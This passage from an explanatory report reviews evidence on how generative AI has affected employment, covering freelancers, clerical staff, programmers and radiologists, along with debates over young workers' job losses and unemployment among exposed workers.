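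American counts, like the global one, show a decline. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in the latest count, a fall of 3.7 percent. A consultancy writing in the magazine thinks the real decline is larger. Some of the decline must be due to offshoring.

These losses are smaller than one might expect from the productivity studies. If every call centre had matched the 14 percent gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found, and customers had asked for no more help, companies would have needed about 12 percent fewer agents. Either many call centres have yet to achieve that gain, or customers are contacting them more.

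### Translators, writers and illustrators

The clearest losses are among freelancers. A company that wants fewer staff translators has to dismiss someone or wait for a resignation, but a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs. Online platforms record every job, so researchers could measure the effect within months of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports that these studies generally found lower demand or earnings for tasks AI does easily, such as writing and translation.

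Estimates of how much work has been lost vary a good deal. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on a large platform and found that those in the most affected writing occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT came out and earned about 5 percent less. Good past reviews didn't protect them. Ozge Demirci and colleagues counted job posts and found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for work with a large manual element. The arrival of image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 percent. The gap between the two studies may be smaller than it looks, because if posts disappear and some freelancers leave the platform, those who remain share the remaining work and each loses less.

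Ole Teutloff and colleagues grouped freelance work by skill into 116 categories. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that ChatGPT could replace fell 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Over the same period, demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but that does little to help translators who can't program.

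These studies give stronger evidence than most that AI caused the losses, because the fall came soon after particular products appeared and was concentrated in the work those products do. But freelance platforms are a small and unusual part of the labour market, where jobs are short and clients have little loyalty. The studies also compare affected freelancers with others on the same platform, and that comparison group changes too if displaced writers start bidding for other kinds of work.

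Evidence on translators outside the platforms is thinner and mostly older. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number for an occupation with roughly 78,000 American workers in 2023, including interpreters and the self-employed. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and employment was still growing for much of it, so the estimate mostly reflects slower growth rather than lost jobs.

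When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in early 2024, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. But illustrators usually know when a regular client has stopped hiring them, and national employment counts often miss such losses because someone with half as many commissions still counts as employed.

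### Designers and clerical staff

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), from the European Central Bank, is the most useful study of official data on office work as a whole. It sorts American occupations by their risk of substitution by AI. An occupation is at high risk if AI can do much of its work and does little to make the person doing it more valuable. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed to AI on the study's index, but the teacher is at lower risk because AI is more helpful in teaching.

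Employment in high-risk occupations, such as graphic designers and economists, fell by more than 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2025. In low-risk occupations, such as electricians and high school teachers, it rose by 13 percent. The high-risk share of all employment fell from 35 to 33 percent. Some industries growing faster than others could explain part of this, so Moder and Pommer also compared occupations within the same industry. Employment growth was still about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones. They found no significant difference in wages.

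It is hard to judge how much of this is due to AI. The gap widened faster after ChatGPT came out, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But the comparison starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and the move to remote work, and clerical jobs had already been declining for decades. Moder and Pommer don't control for whether employers had adopted AI, and their index also covers older kinds of AI, such as image recognition. I expect a good part of the 15 points reflects an older trend of software slowly replacing clerks.

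The decline is slow, even if AI caused all of it. A fall of 4 percent in six years is about 0.7 percent a year, and at that rate employment in a group of occupations would take about a century to halve. For it to halve in five years, as in Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs, it would have to fall by 13 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a much slower decline for financial clerks, a group that includes tellers and bookkeepers, with a loss of 7 percent of jobs between 2025 and 2035, while overall employment grows by 3 percent.

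An average over hundreds of occupations can hide larger losses in a few, possibly including graphic design. On the freelance platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, graphic design posts fell by about 18 percent after image generators became available. But many designers work for employers who also need them to deal with printers, keep a brand consistent and interpret vague client requests, and a freelance logo job involves much less of this work.

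### Programmers

Computer programming is the most exposed occupation on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. If exposure quickly led to job losses, programmers of all ages should have been losing work for some time.

Software developers have not lost work as a group. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford, finds that employment in occupations with a lot of coding is still growing, though more slowly than before. Over the past year, online adverts for software developers grew faster than adverts for other jobs. They had fallen by more than half since early 2022, so some of this growth is recovery. Since 2022, employment has fallen among younger developers but held steady or grown among older ones, so the total looks healthier than recent graduates' experience would suggest.

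Official statistics separate "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's specifications into code, from "software developers", who also work out what the program should do. In March 2025, *The Washington Post* reported from government survey data that the number of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had barely changed. This difference is consistent with AI replacing people who carry out instructions more easily than people who formulate problems. However, the programmer category had been shrinking since the dot-com era, the survey includes few programmers, and companies can reclassify programmers as developers by changing their job titles.

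The slower growth may have causes besides AI. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Both would reduce hiring of programmers even if AI couldn't write code. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10 percent in the two years after adoption. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adopting AI usually means cutting staff.

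### What employers advertise for

Job adverts change sooner than employment does and show which kinds of work employers want more of. Wilbur Chen, Suraj Srinivasan and Saleh Zakerinia compared American adverts before and after ChatGPT's release. Adverts for occupations made up of structured, repetitive tasks fell by about 13 percent, while adverts for analytical, technical or creative work that AI can assist rose by about 20 percent.

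This resembles the split between programmers and developers, and it is better for desk workers as a group than for the workers affected. A payroll clerk can't easily move into the analyst's job the company has started advertising. The result also depends on how one classifies occupations. Writing is creative work, yet freelance writers have been among the first to lose jobs.

Wang and colleagues measured exposure to AI from the tasks in each job advert, rather than using a fixed score for the occupation. They sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million adverts posted online in the United States between January 2021 and June 2025, and used a language model to estimate the share of tasks in each advert that AI could speed up. Average exposure can fall because exposed occupations make up a smaller share of adverts, or because adverts within an occupation include fewer exposed tasks. Suppose half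 of all adverts are for analysts, with 60 percent of their tasks exposed, and half are for nurses, with 20 percent exposed. Average exposure is then 40 percent. If analysts' share of adverts drops to 40 percent, the average falls to 36 percent. If their share stays the same but employers rewrite the analysts' adverts so that 50 percent of the tasks are exposed, the average falls to 35 percent.

From the third quarter of 2023, employers hired less for jobs exposed to AI, which explained 52 percent of the decline in average exposure, and changed the tasks within jobs, which explained 39 percent. The interaction between the two explained the rest. For senior jobs, the shift in hiring explained about 71 percent. Counting job adverts by occupation therefore misses much of what employers are doing, including changes that may keep people in work.

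It is less certain that AI was responsible. Average exposure stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and partly recovered after 2023. Exposure is highest in finance, professional services and information, where rising interest rates could have slowed hiring more than in restaurants or warehouses. Adverts written with chatbots also complicate the study's results. The study measures the mix of adverts rather than their number, so average exposure could fall even if employers were hiring more people for exposed jobs than before.

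### Radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many kinds of scan very well, but the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. Rogelberg puts the increase at 10 percent over a decade, which is less than Althoff and Reichardt found.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent, mainly because most scans no longer needed a second radiologist. If AI saved that much on every kind of scan, it would free about 16 percent of a radiologist's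 day (0.36 × 0.44). A 19 percent rise in the number of patients would then be enough to fill that time, and an ageing population can produce that rise within a decade or so.

Radiologists also have protection that most desk workers lack. Hospitals and insurers generally want a doctor to sign the report and take responsibility for it. Radiologists have been in short supply because the United States limits the number of training places. During a shortage, reducing the work per scan shortens waiting lists long before it eliminates jobs. The growth in the number of radiologists shows that Hinton was wrong about the timing and that an occupation can grow while exposed to AI. It is much weaker evidence about copywriters, who need no licence and have no backlog of work.

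### What the shrinking occupations have in common

| Occupation | Change | Source | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers, US | Down 30 to 43% since 2010 | Burning Glass Institute; Bureau of Labor Statistics | Weak; mostly online banking |
| Call-centre agents, worldwide | Down 5.3% since December 2023 | Revelio Labs | Moderate |
| Contact-centre staff, Philippines | Up about 3.7% in 2025 | The Straits Times | Unclear; offshoring adds jobs |
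| Freelance writers and translators | Demand 20 to 50% below trend after ChatGPT | Teutloff and colleagues | Strong |
| Freelance image creators | Job posts down 17% after image generators | Demirci and colleagues | Strong |
| High-risk occupations, US | Down more than 4%, 2019 to 2025 | Moder and Pommer | Weak to moderate |
| Coding occupations, US | Still growing, but more slowly | SIEPR | Weak for the slowdown |
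| Radiologists, US | Up 10% over a decade | Rogelberg | No loss to explain |

The link between AI and lost work is strongest for freelancers whose work comes in separate pieces. A client can describe a product blurb in a sentence and quickly judge the result. The job seldom includes other work that needs a person, and no rule requires a person to sign it. Jobs lasting a few weeks fell more than longer ones, as one would expect if clients first use AI for work they can hand over completely.

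In most of these occupations, customers also began doing the work themselves with the help of a machine. Callers dialled their own numbers, managers typed their own letters, and account holders deposited cheques with their phones. Now a shopkeeper who needs a page in Spanish pastes it into a chatbot. A better tool for translators could lower prices and bring them more customers, but when customers use the tool themselves, translators get none of the extra demand, however large it is. Americans made far more telephone calls once they could dial for themselves, without creating more work for operators.

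Developers and radiologists have mostly been the ones using AI. That may change for developers, since people with no training can already have an AI agent build them a small program. If companies start getting their larger systems this way too, demand for software could grow enormously without creating much work for programmers.

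## Whether young workers are being shut out of exposed jobs

The split between younger and older software developers may be part of a wider pattern in desk work. Firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so displacement should appear first among people trying to enter a field.

The best-known evidence that young workers are being shut out of exposed jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used payroll records to follow employment by age and exposure to AI, and published a substantial revision in August 2026. They suspect that AI is affecting young workers first, as gas in a mine affected canaries before it harmed the miners.

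### The payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for American firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a fixed panel of these firms, with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026 covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Because the panel is fixed, the employees of new ADP customers aren't counted as job growth. The economists divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou exposure score.

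For workers of all ages, they found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the panel rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were therefore 89 in June 2026. If those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would have been 110:

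89 ÷ 110 = 0.81.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs. The actual fall was 11 percent, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in those other jobs. A boom in hiring young electricians would widen the gap even if young desk workers were no worse off.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent. This makes it hard to attribute the young workers' losses to a general decline in those occupations, which should have hurt older workers too.

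The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline, and the November version reported 16 percent. Neither is directly comparable with the newer 19 percent figure. The earlier figures come from regressions that compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that changed hiring across the whole firm, while the 19 percent figure has no such adjustment. Without the adjustment, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in eleven months.

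The adjusted estimates have also become less stable. For the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched ADP's job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes. When they applied their original rules for selecting firms, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations was less than half as large as in the first version and no longer statistically significant. The decline in the next fifth persisted. The simple comparison they now emphasise requires fewer modelling choices but also rules out fewer explanations other than AI.

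### Which jobs and which workers

The gap exists because firms have cut their hiring of young people more for exposed jobs than for other jobs. Since 2022, young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as young people in other jobs. But a firm that hires fewer young people can quickly end up with fewer 22- to 25-year-olds even without layoffs, because workers leave that age group when they turn 26.

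Programmers account for little of the result. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

If AI is the cause, the losses should be largest where people use it to automate work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of whether people use Claude to automate a task or to help them do it. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero over 50. Using Claude for help with tasks had no clear link to young people's employment, but occupations one standard deviation higher on this kind of use had about 2 points more employment growth at ages 41 to 49.

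This is the best evidence in the study that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect automated jobs more than assisted ones. It isn't conclusive, because jobs that are easy to automate, such as answering routine customer questions, are often also easy to send abroad.

The study also suggests why AI might affect beginners more than their seniors. It distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. A new accounting graduate knows the rules for depreciation, and a language model trained on the same textbooks can also state them. An accountant with twenty years' experience also knows things the textbooks don't cover, such as which clients tend to withhold bad news until the last week of the audit.

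To test this, the economists had a language model rate 7,514 job titles for codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs with a lot of codified knowledge, while older people's grew faster in jobs with a lot of tacit knowledge. The first pattern is no longer significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may just reflect a problem with graduate jobs. The second pattern remains significant after the same adjustment.

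In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent. The fall was smallest in the states that use Claude least. However, the states with heavy AI use may well also be the ones where technology hiring slumped.

### Government records and firms that adopt AI

ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, but a study of government records found a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used employers' administrative records to follow workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, their statistically adjusted employment fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. A fall in hiring was again the main cause, and the pattern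 appeared in most sectors.

Tucker also found that the rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025. This is only limited good news, because an industry that has shrunk can hire at the same rate and still have fewer openings. For example, an industry that employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If it shrinks to 75 and hires 30, the rate is the same, but there are ten fewer openings a year.

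Neither Tucker nor the Stanford economists can see which employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closer, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

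Junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with that at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The decline was similar when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a shock that affected the whole firm equally can't explain it. Slower hiring was again the main reason, as juniors at adopting firms had become less likely to leave.

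Hosseini and Lichtinger explain why firms may not hire more novices, even though early experiments found that AI helped novices most. In their account, AI reduces demand for juniors by taking over some of their tasks and letting fewer juniors do the rest. It could also raise demand by letting juniors do work that used to require a senior. In the job adverts, tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior posts at firms that adopted it, but there was little sign of senior tasks moving into those posts to replace them.

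A 9 percent fall relative to other firms doesn't mean that the country has lost 9 percent of its junior jobs. If an adopting firm turns down a graduate and a competitor hires the same person, the comparison counts both the loss at one firm and the gain at the other, even though the graduate has a job. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have already been planning to employ fewer juniors. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026), however, cites a study that links the adoption of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

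### Whether the trouble began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline started before firms had AI worth using, which is evidence against AI as the cause. They used monthly claims for unemployment insurance to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk in exposed occupations is normally well below that in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. The risk in exposed occupations then levelled off instead of rising further as AI spread.

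These claims reveal little about beginners, because someone who has never had a job usually can't file one. But Frank and colleagues also examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than 10 million people and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. That gap also opened before ChatGPT. The Harvard economist David Deming similarly thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

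Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed jobs were already on different paths. During the pandemic, office staff could work from home while restaurants closed, so young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Since mid-2020, this relative employment has fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came later, leaving it well below its pre-pandemic level.

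This is a good answer to the view that the whole decline is a return to normal, but it doesn't identify what caused the 17 points. The economists have conceded that AI can't be responsible for all of the early decline. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that, after adjusting for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024.

A decline caused by AI is more likely to have started in 2024 than in 2022, because firms needed time to adopt the technology. But Tucker, like Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that junior hiring fell almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. If AI caused all these declines, the studies should agree more closely on when its effect began.

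Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon, though they can't test this directly. If so, AI caused the decline before it was doing any of the juniors' tasks, and hiring could recover if firms expected too much. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this explanation, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans. What managers say in an experiment may differ from what they do when they actually hire, but the early start of the decline is still a weakness in the argument that AI caused it.

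### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown

In Frank and colleagues' data, exposed occupations began to deteriorate just as interest rates started to rise. The researchers found that the shrinking difference in unemployment risk closely follows the US Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Once they accounted for this, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more about what happened after ChatGPT's release. Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, also rejected the AI explanation. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, they called the payroll study's diagnosis "flawed".

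The Stanford economists replied by estimating how employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates than average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but is barely exposed to AI. In their regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for interest rates.

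This evidence is less decisive than it looks because the estimates of sensitivity come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and don't separate younger from older workers. They could easily miss the effect of expensive credit on a software company that depends on investors' money. Tucker used a different method and also found that exposed industries weren't especially sensitive, but estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025.

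The best argument against interest rates as the main cause of the decline is that rates have come down since their 2023 peak, while the gap in the payroll data has kept widening. The close match that Frank and colleagues found is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many lasting changes began in 2022.

A general reluctance to hire is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames graduates' difficulties on a labour market in which firms do little hiring or firing. Even if firms cut hiring equally across all jobs, exposed jobs could lose more young workers, because many of these jobs require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. A 22-year-old cook may have been working since 18 and so not need a new employer.

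Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. People start exposed and unexposed jobs at more similar ages when no degree is required, so a hiring slowdown alone shouldn't produce the gap. This reply seems fairly strong, although their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its employment figures fluctuate more.

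### Remote work

Deming suspects the cause is remote work instead. A junior who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so employers may prefer someone who already knows the job. The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because both affect much the same occupations. Software developers are highly exposed to both, while electricians have little exposure to either.

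Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in the more exposed occupation by 2025. The gap was about the same for exposure to remote work. When they analysed both together, the link with remote work remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

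Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll records and got the opposite result. The link with AI became stronger, and the decline linked to remote work disappeared. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior hires mainly by the seniority of the post, while the payroll study used age. The two datasets also cover different employers. When two explanations overlap this much, small differences in the data can change which one appears correct, so neither result should carry much weight on its own.

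Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are fairly exposed to AI, but a widely used classification counts their jobs as ones people can't do from home. Among jobs of this kind, young people's employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which remote work can't easily explain. Remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, whereas the gap between more and less exposed jobs was still growing in 2026. AI and remote work could both be contributing, particularly since firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI.

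### Education

Education is the most serious problem for the payroll study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline for the most exposed jobs shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only marginally significant. In their panel of firms that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19 to 6 points and is no longer significant.

Young graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, and without an adjustment for education that harm could be counted as an effect of AI. But AI may be hurting graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The economists treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range, which seems right.

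More data of the same kind won't narrow the range much, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. That leaves no graduate jobs with low exposure to compare with the highly exposed ones. Among jobs that employ few graduates, where such a comparison is possible, young people's employment rose in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, so a problem confined to graduates can't be the whole explanation.

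### Smaller gaps in national surveys

The ADP payroll panel overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

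In professional, information and financial services, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. The results differ mainly in education, health and public administration. There, the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the payroll records show it growing 7 points less. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Young people may also have found office jobs in hospitals, schools and government while banks and consultancies were cutting back. In that case, the payroll records could be accurate for the firms they cover and still overstate the loss across the country.

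Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the number of young people in exposed jobs with the number in other jobs. They then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 30 to 49. They found practically no relative decline until June 2025, but a decline of about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. The number of young people in exposed jobs was still about the same as in 2022, so the relative decline came entirely from growth elsewhere. The estimate also shrinks to about 2 percent, and could be zero, when each combination of occupation and state counts equally.

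### Similar declines after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen also looked for the same pattern in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. They used the same government records as Tucker and applied today's ranking of industries by exposure to the technology. The table shows how employment changed from the year before each recession to its end, in 21 states with complete records.

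| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline for the young in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The relative decline in the bottom row was almost the same each time, so factors other than AI can push young people out of these industries. Employers there seem to stop recruiting and protect experienced staff whenever they become cautious, as a law firm might cancel a year's trainee intake but keep its partners.

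The rest of the table is less damaging to the AI explanation. In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment has been stable or slightly higher. There was also no recession between 2022 and 2025. Meng and Chen found a relative decline of less than 8 percent, or none at all, in nearly all the periods they examined between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the recession, so 16 percent is unusual for a growing economy. AI is a reasonable candidate to explain why young workers had a recession-sized loss without a recession.

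But the evidence is weaker within sectors. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, they got a gap at least as large as the real one about 12 percent of the time. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect trouble in a few sectors, such as information and finance, rather than AI exposure.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If young people can't get into exposed jobs, more of them should be unemployed, especially graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this effect in the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for it to be visible. They used Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree.

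Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many start looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

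SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. They are much less likely to work in exposed jobs, so at least part of the rise probably has a broader cause than AI.

The steady summer figures are compatible with the payroll study. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the panel were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11 percent fall in those occupations reduces the 57 to about 51, and a 10 percent rise in the others increases the remaining 43 to about 47, so total employment in the age group falls from 100 to 98. Gains in the less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, even though the gap between the more and less exposed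 occupations is 19 percent.

National figures also suggest that the overall loss is small. According to Meng and Chen, the share of all Americans aged 22 to 25 with a job fell from 72.3 percent in the first ten months of 2022 to 72.0 percent between July 2025 and September 2026. EPI reports that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years.

The unemployment figures may also miss some graduates. A graduate who can't find a job as an analyst and enrols in a master's programme, for example, is outside the group Fairlie and Wu studied. The survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go unnoticed. But if AI had shut out a large share of them and they had nowhere else to go, the rise should have been visible by the summer of 2026.

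A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but manages a restaurant instead counts as employed in all of these figures. Exposed jobs tend to pay more, so being shut out of them can lower someone's earnings even if they are never unemployed. The graduate also misses the early training that leads to a senior analyst's job, which may not affect their pay for another ten years.

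## Whether unemployment among exposed workers has risen

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Before rounding, it was 4.03 percent, the lowest since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026). The rate was slightly lower than it had been eighteen months earlier, when Amodei warned that AI could push it to 10 to 20 percent.

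His forecast still has years to run, and the national unemployment rate could be low even if more desk workers were out of work, provided fewer cooks and builders were. Government statisticians don't publish a separate rate for jobs exposed to AI, so economists have to calculate one from surveys that ask unemployed people about their last job.

### Exposed workers compared with others

In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who have none. Observed exposure depends on how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3 percent.

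The estimate comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups have changed. Suppose unemployment rose from 3 to 4 percent among exposed workers and from 5 to 5.5 percent among the others. The relative rise for exposed workers would be half a percentage point. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The actual relative rise since ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from zero.

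Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers of about one percentage point. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce had been out of work, unemployment in the exposed quarter would have risen from 3 to 43 percent, and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent. Even a doubling from 3 to 6 percent, as in the recession of 2007 to 2009, should have been visible. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that exposed workers had suffered anything like mass unemployment by early 2026. But a rise of slightly less than one point could have gone unnoticed, and one point in a quarter of the labour force is more than 400,000 people.

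Meng and Chen repeated the calculation with data up to January 2026 and found a relative rise of 0.21 points, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.58. They found a rise of 0.31 points between November 2015 and January 2019, long before ChatGPT, so a change as small as the recent one can evidently happen without generative AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25. Their unemployment rate in exposed occupations was flat, but fewer of them were starting jobs there. Each month, about 2 percent of young workers started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT came out, the rate for the most exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just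 statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different ones or gone back to university, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly updates an analysis of AI and jobs. Its edition of 14 October 2026 reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

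The evidence from California's unemployment insurance claims is more mixed. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026 in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. But claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with little exposure did not noticeably change. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were particularly high in information and professional services.

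One would expect AI to affect these places first, but they are also where technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so the claims alone can't show the cause. Claims also haven't kept rising. In September 2026, the three-month average for highly exposed occupations fell by 4 or 9 percent, depending on how Hyman and colleagues measured exposure. Claims data also leave out most freelancers, who usually can't file claims and have suffered some of the clearest losses.

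Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs do find that industries that use AI more have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and the relationship is statistically significant (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). But industries differ in many other ways, including how much they over-hired and how they respond to interest rates. I would put more weight on the comparisons between occupations, though those have some of the same weaknesses.

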